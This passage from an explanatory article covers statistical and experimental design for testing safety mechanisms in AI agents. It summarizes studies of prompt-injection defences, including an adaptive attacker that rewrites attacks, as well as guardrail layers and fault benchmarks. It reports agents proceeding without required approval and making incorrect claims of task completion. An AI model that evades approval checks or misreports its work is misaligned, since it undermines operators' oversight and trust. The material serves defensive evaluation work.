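| | Wrongful refund with the gate on | No wrongful refund with the gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refund with the gate off | 18 | 12 |
| No wrongful refund with the gate off | 2 | 168 |

There were 30 wrongful refunds with the gate off and 20 with it on. McNemar's exact test uses only the 14 e-mails for which the arms disagree. If the gate had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 14 tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2. There are 1, 14 and 91 ways to get zero, one and two heads, and the split could favour either side:

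p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 212 / 16,384 ≈ 0.013

*ChannelGuard* (2026), a study of defences for teams of agents, gives the same formula for comparing protected and unprotected agents. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) also uses McNemar's test to compare agents with and without rule-based guardrails.

An unpaired test ignores which outcomes belong to the same e-mail and compares 30 in 200 with 20 in 200. The usual chi-squared test gives p ≈ 0.13. Both analyses estimate that the gate lowers the rate by 5 percentage points. In the paired analysis, the 95% interval for this fall is 1.4 to 8.6 points. In the unpaired analysis, the interval runs from a rise of 1.5 points to a fall of 11.5. The paired analysis is correct here because the shop designed the experiment in pairs.

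McNemar's test is of little use in a replay because a gate that can only block never adds a wrongful refund there. A single blocked wrongful refund proves that the gate had an effect, so the shop should report the size of that effect. If the gate prevents 40 wrongful refunds among 1,000 e-mails, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would prevent among similar e-mails is about 3% to 5.4%.

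For other outcomes, such as the amount of money lost, the shop can use a paired bootstrap. A program repeatedly draws 200 pairs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and records how much the average difference varies. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, resampled its own results 10,000 times to compare models used as guardrails. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was more accurate than GPT 5.1 by 16.6 ± 5.9 points. GPT 5.1's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3.1 ± 6.2 points, which could easily be chance.

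### Repeated runs and similar e-mails

McNemar's test assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. Suppose the shop wrote only 40 scenarios and reworded each one five times. If the gate recognises a false claim in one wording, it will probably recognise it in the other four, so the pairs form clusters. Sakib gives a formula for this kind of situation, in which a group of G outcomes with correlation λ counts as G/(1 + (G − 1)λ) independent outcomes. If the differences within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the five pairs from each scenario count as 5/3 independent pairs, and all 200 count as only about 67.

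Huyut's bank has this structure because four models handled the same 156 cases. The arms disagreed in 28 pairs, 24 one way and 4 the other, for which McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.0002. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs are not independent.

The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each scenario and analyse the 40 averages. The bootstrap should then draw whole scenarios instead of single e-mails. Canale and Soulis use a sign-flip test, which also works on these averages. If the gate had no effect, each scenario's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test therefore flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the overall average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

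If the shop continues each e-mail five times per arm, it should average the five results rather than count them as five e-mails. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) pooled five sets of 200 trials into a single interval, on the grounds that the trials were independent and the sets shared no state. Five runs of the same 200 e-mails would not be independent, because an unusually hard e-mail would affect five results at once.

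Extra repeats reduce the randomness of each e-mail's result, but they don't show how the gate handles other e-mails. In *ReplayRCA*, using only one of the five continuations would have changed a model's score by 3.2 points on average. Canale and Soulis calculate that it would take about 84 failed runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two of the leading models, and about 337 for a 5-point difference. Once each e-mail has a few continuations, the shop will usually learn more from new scenarios than from further repeats.

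### Testing several outcomes

The shop may also compare lost legitimate refunds, time per e-mail, complaints and cost. If the gate has no effect on any of five independent outcomes, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Holm's method limits this risk to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. For each subsequent p-value, it reduces the divisor by one, and it stops at the first p-value that fails. Suppose three outcomes have p-values of 0.013, 0.03 and 0.20. The first passes because it is below 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167, but the second fails because it is above 0.05/2 = 0.025. If the shop had tested a fourth outcome, even 0.013 would have failed, because the limit would have been 0.05/4 = 0.0125. With the 78 comparisons in *ReplayRCA*, the smallest p-value would have had to be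 below about 0.0006 to pass.

The shop can avoid most of this drawback by naming wrongful refunds as its main outcome in advance and describing the others as exploratory. It also needs no correction if it will install the gate only when two tests both succeed, for example one for fewer wrongful refunds and one for an acceptable loss of legitimate refunds. Requiring both makes a false approval less likely.

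### When the experiment finds no difference

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a gate has no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. To show that two arms are practically the same, the experimenter must first choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. The arms count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within the margin in both directions. A noninferiority test, such as the one Moutesidis planned, checks only the direction in which the new arm is worse.

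For legitimate refunds, the natural question is whether the mechanism is noninferior, meaning that it doesn't lower the share paid by more than an acceptable margin. Suppose the shop would accept a drop of up to 2 percentage points. The table gives four invented results.

| Change in legitimate refunds paid | 95% interval | Difference detected? | Loss shown to be under 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
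| −0.5 points | −3.0 to 2.0 | No | No |
| −0.5 points | −1.2 to 0.2 | No | Yes |
| −1.0 points | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −3.0 points | −3.8 to −2.2 | Yes | No |

The first two results have the same estimate and neither is statistically significant, but only the second shows that the gate is acceptable. In the third, the gate certainly loses some legitimate refunds, but few enough for the shop to accept. The margin has to be based on the loss the shop can tolerate, and it belongs in the plan with the other predictions.

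Seeing no harm in a set of runs also calls for caution, because the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate of wrongful refunds is r, the chance of seeing none in 60 independent runs is (1 − r)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 4.9%, so seeing none puts a 95% upper bound of about 4.9% on the true rate. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this bound.

*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) applies this kind of bound to its method for choosing guardrails. It counts a 5% limit on violations as met only if the one-sided 95% upper bound is below 5%. A shop with the same standard would need at least 59 runs without a wrongful refund, or 93 runs with only one. To show a rate below 1%, it would need 299 runs without any, or 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1%. These numbers apply only to e-mails like those in the test, so sixty runs of a single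 e-mail would provide almost no evidence about the others.

If neither arm has a wrongful refund in 60 runs, the gate had nothing to stop. The shop could then use e-mails more likely to mislead the planner, or replay saved proposals known to break the rules.

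## Does the result hold in the whole system?

Even a precise measurement of the refund gate's effect may apply only to the system in which the experiment ran. The effect may change when the shop switches another safety mechanism on or off, replaces its planner, or receives e-mails from people who have learned what the gate checks.

### Two gates that block the same refunds

Suppose the planner again proposes 60 wrongful refunds, and the shop's payment provider runs its own check, which happens to reject the same 40 as the shop's gate.

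| Shop's gate | Provider's check | Wrongful refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 60 |
| On | Off | 20 |
| Off | On | 20 |
| On | On | 20 |

Removing either mechanism from the full system changes nothing, but removing both lets 40 more wrongful refunds through. If two teams each tested one mechanism by removing it, both would report that theirs does nothing, and a shop that removed both because of those reports would go from 20 wrongful refunds to 60. Testing each mechanism by adding it to a bare system overstates their combined effect. Each seems to prevent 40 wrongful refunds, and the sum, 80, is more than the planner proposed.

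Two mechanisms interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is on. Let N(a, b) be the number of wrongful refunds, where a is 1 if the shop's gate is on and 0 if it is off, and b is the same for the provider's check. The interaction is the gate's effect with the check on, minus its effect with the check off:

[N(1, 1) − N(0, 1)] − [N(1, 0) − N(0, 0)] = (20 − 20) − (20 − 60) = 40

If the interaction were zero, the gate would prevent the same number of refunds with or without the check. The interaction here is 40 because the gate and the check are completely redundant.

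Other mechanisms work only in combination. For example, a monitor might flag suspicious refunds while a separate hold blocks payment of any flagged refund. The monitor can't block payments itself, and the hold has nothing to block unless the monitor flags it. Adding just one of them to a bare system therefore prevents nothing, but removing either one from the full system loses the whole benefit.

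Redundancy can still be worth having. If the shop's gate crashes, the provider's check will block those 40 refunds. A removal test doesn't measure this benefit, because the gate is working throughout the test.

### How many arms does each design need?

The experimenter can add one mechanism at a time to a bare system (an additive design), remove one at a time from the full system (a subtractive design), or run every combination (a factorial design).

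| Design | Arms for k mechanisms | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | Effect it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | k + 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 | Each mechanism with all others off |
| Subtractive | k + 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 | Each mechanism with all others on |
| Factorial | 2ᵏ | 8 | 32 | 1,024 | Each mechanism in every combination |

With three mechanisms, the additive and subtractive arms together already make up all eight combinations. Each further mechanism doubles the size of the factorial design. The extra arms hardly matter in a replay of written rules, but in a live comparison every arm needs its own planner runs.

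In a factorial design, half of the arms have a given mechanism on and half have it off, so every run helps to estimate the average effect of every mechanism. But with two mechanisms and equal groups of independent runs, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of an average effect, so estimating the interaction as precisely takes four times as many runs. Moutesidis's small follow-up could therefore easily have missed an interaction.

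The design should depend on the decision the team has to make. A team that has no safety mechanisms and can add only one needs the additive design, while a team considering removing an existing mechanism needs the subtractive one. A team choosing which of several mechanisms to keep needs to test combinations, at least of those that might overlap.

### Eight versions of one defence

In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a full factorial experiment on a defence that examines each tool call just before it executes. The defence has three layers. Path confinement blocks a call that could let secret or untrusted data reach an unsafe effect. The authority check tests whether the user's request permits what the call would do. Boundary adaptation adjusts how the software handles calls at the point of execution, and its main benefit is fewer refusals.

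Using the model Qwen-3.8-27B, they compared all eight combinations on the same 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks, which gave 9,336 scored outcomes. The table gives percentages for three of the benchmarks. AgentDojo contains malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, PASB also includes attacks on a personal assistant's memory, and MCPTox contains poisoned tool descriptions.

| Layers switched on | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | PASB: attacks that succeeded | MCPTox: refusals |
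|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 76.8 | 41.4 | 42.2 |
| Path | 0 | 13.6 | 31.0 | 78.4 |
| Authority | 0 | 64.6 | 0 | 99.3 |
| Boundary | 33.3 | 76.8 | 41.4 | 0.8 |
| Path and authority | 0 | 65.2 | 0 | 98.5 |
| Path and boundary | 0 | 13.6 | 39.7 | 46.5 |
| Authority and boundary | 0 | 66.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| All three | 0 | 67.2 | 0 | 2.3 |

On AgentDojo, path confinement and the authority check overlap like the two refund gates. Either one alone stopped every attack, so removing any single layer from the full defence made no difference to security. On PASB, path confinement alone still let through 31.0% of attacks, so the two layers aren't interchangeable.

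One layer can also change how much another disrupts the agent's tasks. Path confinement alone cut completed AgentDojo tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, but adding it to the authority check did not reduce task completion. This is probably because the software that comes with the authority check can restore permitted calls that path confinement has blocked, as it did in logged runs of another benchmark, AgentDyn. An experimenter who tested path confinement only on a bare system would have rejected it as too disruptive.

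Every arm, including the one with no defence, used the same software to run the agent, select the cases and score the results. Li and colleagues call this a wrapper-matched baseline. However, they took the complete defence's results from existing run records instead of running that arm again.

They also withdrew an earlier selection of cases for the ASB benchmark. Their first analysis took the first forty rows of each results file, which was the right number of cases but not the forty chosen for the experiment. They corrected this by matching cases on the agent's name, the attack tool and the user's first message. The old selection gave 65 completed tasks out of 280, while the corrected count for the complete defence is 84.

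ASB is also an example of the paper's warning that a layer's security benefit can't be measured where no attack succeeds without it. None of the 280 ASB cases ended in a successful attack in any arm, but in the full benchmark, attacks on the same undefended model succeeded in 13% to 89% of cases, depending on the type of attack. The undefended agent in the factorial also completed none of its ASB tasks. An agent that completes none of its tasks may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions, so these cases may not have tested the defence. Li and colleagues confirmed that the zeros for completed tasks came from the official scoring program but could not explain them.

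The factorial experiment used one model and one random seed, and Li and colleagues don't claim that any difference is statistically significant. They also acknowledge that the full combination showed no more security benefit than smaller ones.

### Adding and removing parts of a long workflow

*Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents at the telecommunications company ZTE that turn requirements into technical designs over more than 200 steps. It measured completion, quality and speed rather than harm, but used both an additive and a subtractive design. One addition was a control structure that checks each step's output before the next step can use it and saves progress outside the model. The other was a better search of the company's documents. The additive study ran 120 cases 13 times in each arm.

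| Arm | Workflows completed (%) | Recall | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 50.0 | 0.45 | 440 |
| With control structure | 75.0 | 0.55 | 250 |
| With document search | 60.0 | 0.82 | 400 |
| With both | 90.0 | 0.88 | 170 |
| Longer prompt and more retries | 60.0 | 0.56 | 415 |

The control structure mainly improved completion and speed, while document search mainly improved recall, the share of the required content that the agent produced. The last arm used as much computation as the arm with both additions, but its workflow completion rate was 30 percentage points lower, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

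The first four arms form a two-by-two factorial. Document search raised completion by 10 points in the bare agent and by 15 with the control structure, so the interaction is 5 points.

In the subtractive study, the full system completed 88.3% of workflows. Removing the output checks lowered this to 65.8%, and removing the saved state lowered it to 70.8%. Removing document search lowered it to 84.2%, as did removing the separation between the model that writes and the one that evaluates. These four losses add up to 48.3 points, but removing everything lowered completion by only 38.3 points. The parts therefore depend on one another, and adding their separate losses counts some of the effect twice.

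Wang and colleagues describe the two studies as independent experiments with different cases. Yet the bare agent has the same completion rate, recall, precision and time in both, and these values also match the company's earlier field measurements. This agreement is unlikely if they measured each baseline anew, so the exact sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction.

### Removing the layer or the model

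*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested an assistant for control-room operators, using a simulation of the Greek electricity transmission network. A language model proposes analyses, and a software layer enforces four rules: it runs only listed tools, limits the number of steps, requires an operator's approval for actions with side effects, and takes every number in an answer from calculated results.

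The study switches off protections one at a time to show what each adds to the others. It also compares the full system with a version that lacks the whole protection layer, to show what the protections do together, and with a version that lacks the language model, to show how much of the task ordinary software could do without it.

With the layer, all four rules held in 1,416 runs, covering 118 tasks, four models and three repeats. Without it, the same model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it, and only 39.2% of its answers contained numbers supported by the calculations.

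The 45 out of 45 result mainly shows that the mechanism activated, because nothing else in the system asked for approval. The 39.2% is more informative, since the model could have copied the numbers correctly by itself. Mylonas and colleagues calculate from the 1,416 runs that the rules hold at least 99.8% of the time, with about 95% confidence. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the 118 tasks contain only 87 different requests and each one ran many times.

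### From a scripted agent to three language models

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested a set of mechanisms in three stages, moving from strict isolation to more realistic conditions. In the study's benchmark, AFT-Bench, each pair of runs uses the same task, starting state, fault, agent and model, and only the interface between the agent and its tools changes.

One of the faults could easily affect the refund agent. The executor pays a customer $80, but its reply gets lost, so the planner receives only a timeout. A failed payment could produce the same timeout, so even a much better model could not determine from it whether the customer was paid. Retrying after a successful payment would pay the customer twice, and giving up after a failed one would leave the customer unpaid.

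An interface can solve this by letting the planner look up whether the payment happened, or by giving each refund an identifier so that a repeated request pays only once.

In the first stage, a scripted program made the agent's decisions, which avoided the randomness of a language model. This let Wang check that each fault occurred and that each mechanism acted on it. Wang also tested the scoring on cases with known violations and cases without any, so that a count of zero could not come from a detector that never fires. Wang then froze the tasks, faults, mechanisms and scoring rules.

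The second stage repeated the main safety tests on a SQLite database, which keeps its data after a program ends. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate actions and three unsafe ones, while the stronger interfaces produced none. This makes it less likely that the first results depended on the simulator, which held everything in temporary memory.

In the third stage, Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed six workloads, producing 2,385 rows of results in total. When calls to a provider failed, Wang resumed the unfinished cases rather than filling in missing results. The table shows the five reliability and safety comparisons, pooled over the three models.

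| Fault | Mechanism | Outcome it reduced | Pairs | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after an action | Recognising repeated requests | Duplicate effects | 72 | 56.9 (37.5 to 76.4) |
| Data or permissions changed after planning | Checking again before acting | Unsafe commits | 72 | 50.0 (30.6 to 68.1) |
| Tool reports the wrong result | Verifying the actual state | Incorrect completion claims | 144 | 27.8 (18.1 to 37.5) |
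| Connection interrupted | Resuming the same request | Failed recoveries | 72 | 100 |
| Program loses its working state | Saving state elsewhere | Failed recoveries | 72 | 100 |

An unsafe commit is an action based on outdated data or withdrawn permission. Wang counted it as correct when the agent stopped because a record had changed, since counting only finished tasks as successes would have made the safest response a failure.

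The two reductions of 100 points are the least surprising, because Wang designed each fault so that recovery would depend on the missing mechanism. They are therefore weak evidence of how often the mechanism would help in practice.

The benefit of verification depended on the model. It reduced incorrect claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but by 0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious about claiming success. The average reduction of 27.8 points therefore doesn't describe any of the three models. A company using GPT-5.6 Sol might pay for verification and gain nothing on these tasks, but need it after switching to another model.

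Wang fixed the analysis plan before looking at the combined results but did not register it publicly. The comparison between models also uses only eight groups of tasks, so Wang treats it as exploratory. It is still good evidence that a mechanism's effect can depend on the model as well as on the other mechanisms.

### Is the result about an artificial system?

A controlled comparison may measure something that never happens outside the experiment. AFT-Bench causes the faults deliberately, whereas a shop might lose a reply only once in 10,000 refunds. If the 56.9-point reduction applied to that shop, recognising repeated requests would prevent about six duplicate payments per 100,000 refunds. Wang likewise presents the results as the effects of mechanisms when a fault occurs, not as estimates of how common the faults are.

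Field results avoid this problem, but they may reflect several changes at once. After ZTE introduced its new system, the share of workflows completed without human help rose from 50% to 100%, and the time fell from 440 to 159 minutes. These are the outcomes the company cares about. But control, document search and evaluation all changed together, and Wang and colleagues state that they can't identify from the field comparison what any single part contributed. They ran the additive and subtractive studies for this reason.

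The objection is therefore right about the size of the benefit a shop should expect, but field results still don't replace isolation. The shop can predict the gate's effect in normal operation by multiplying its effect on each kind of request, measured in the experiment, by the frequency of that kind in the shop's own logs. To check the prediction, it could put the gate in observe mode for a small random share of live e-mails, with a limit on the amount at risk. A large gap between the predicted and actual results would suggest that the experiment left out something important.

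### New models, new requests and people who adapt

A defence tested with one model may work less well with another. In the full *PACE* benchmarks, the worst type of AgentDojo attack succeeded without a defence in 48% of cases against Qwen and in almost every case against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-5.6-luna. With the complete defence, the rates were 0%, 5.1% and 8.1%, respectively. The factorial experiment used only Qwen, so its finding that either of two layers stops every AgentDojo attack may not hold for the other models.

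A different mix of requests can change the gate's effect just as much. The refund gate blocks all 40 proposals that break its rules but none of the 20 based on false claims about parcels, so it prevents two thirds of the wrongful refunds. If next year's 60 wrongful proposals contain 10 rule violations and 50 false parcel claims, the same gate will prevent only one sixth. The shop can anticipate this by reporting the effect separately for each kind of request.

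Li and colleagues found a similar difference in how much their defence reduces task completion. On the full AgentDyn benchmark, it lowered the share of tasks that Qwen completed from 63.4% to 60.5%. On the 60 AgentDyn cases in the factorial, the share fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

Customers who want money may change their requests because of the gate. Once they learn that it rejects orders older than thirty days, they can claim that a recent parcel never arrived. A fixed set of e-mails can't include these changed requests.

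Li and colleagues simulated an adaptive attacker in a small experiment with 30 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. A language model repeatedly rewrote the attack after seeing the agent's tool calls and the defence's decisions, with up to 50 attempts per combination. Against the undefended agent, the original attack succeeded in 12 combinations and rewritten versions succeeded in 9 more, which a test with fixed attacks would have missed. No attack succeeded against the complete defence, although the agent tried to make the attacker's call 157 times. The 95% interval for the defence's failure rate is 0% to 11.4%.

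All 30 goals required something the user had not authorised, which is what the authority check tests for. In an audit of 629 combinations from the same benchmark, about 40% did not fail that check, and the adaptive search included none of those. The attacker was also the same model as the agent, and a stronger one might have found an attack that worked.

Employees who know that a gate checks every refund may adapt too, by reading the requests less carefully, which would reduce the gate's net benefit. The control-room study's main rule on approval only checks that an approval came before each action, so it doesn't test whether a busy operator would notice a bad action.

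### A proposed reporting standard

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* proposes a standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused its later behaviour. Researchers should restore a saved state, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue, rather than judge the cause by reading a transcript. They should also include a replay certificate, which states how often restored runs agreed with an unaltered reference run.

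How closely a restored run must match a live one depends on the claim. The shop needs an exact replay to claim that the gate would have stopped a wrongful refund in a particular live run. To claim that the gate lowers the rate of wrongful refunds by 5 percentage points, the shop needs restored runs that behave like live ones on average, within a margin chosen beforehand.

The paper shows that comparing copies restored from the same snapshot can miss a fault in the snapshot. The researchers saved 24 states of a simulated environment and continued each one with a fixed script instead of a language model. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, the continuation differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states, even though the snapshots had identical hashes. With a failure rate of 20%, it differed in 20. Five copies restored from each snapshot always agreed with one another. The snapshots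 had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it made all 24 continuations match the live run.

The final scores never differed, so checking outcomes alone would also have missed the fault. To learn what would have happened in the original run, the shop should therefore compare an unaltered continuation with the live run, as well as comparing the arms with each other.

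This short position paper is about explaining failures, not about safety mechanisms, and its own measurements don't apply the full standard. But its main requirements apply easily to gate experiments, because these also change one thing at a saved point.

### What a report should disclose

For each rate, Li and colleagues recorded the number of events, valid cases, invalid cases and technical failures. If a run with the defence was missing a required call to it, they counted the run as invalid, not as a success for the defence. If a measure had no eligible cases, they reported it as not applicable instead of zero.

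Readers also need evidence that the surrounding mechanisms were working. Before ZTE's redesign, 7 of the 12 review-rule files were empty, and the system treated each empty file as a pass. A list of installed mechanisms would have made that system look much better protected than it was.

The table lists what others would need to judge how far a result applies.

| What to disclose | What readers can judge from it |
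|---|---|
| The treatment in one sentence, and what "off" means | Whether the effect belongs to one mechanism or a bundle |
| Every other mechanism present, with evidence that it acted | Whether overlap could hide or exaggerate the effect |
| All arms, including failed and withdrawn analyses | Whether the published comparison was one of many |
| Models, versions, settings and dates for each arm | Whether drift or a different model could change the result |
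| How the researchers chose the inputs, and how many there are of each kind | Whether the mix resembles the reader's own |
| The rate of harm in the baseline arm | Whether the mechanism had anything to prevent |
| Events, valid cases, invalid cases and technical failures for each rate | Whether broken runs could look like safe ones |
| Whether faults arose naturally or the researchers caused them | Whether the effect needs adjusting for how often faults occur |
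| What the arms shared, and how well restored runs matched live ones | Whether the result is a direct or total effect, and whether it applies to individual runs |
| Results for each model and kind of input, with intervals | Whether an average hides cases with no benefit |
| Whether attackers, agents or staff could adapt, and how many attempts they had | Whether the effect is likely to last |
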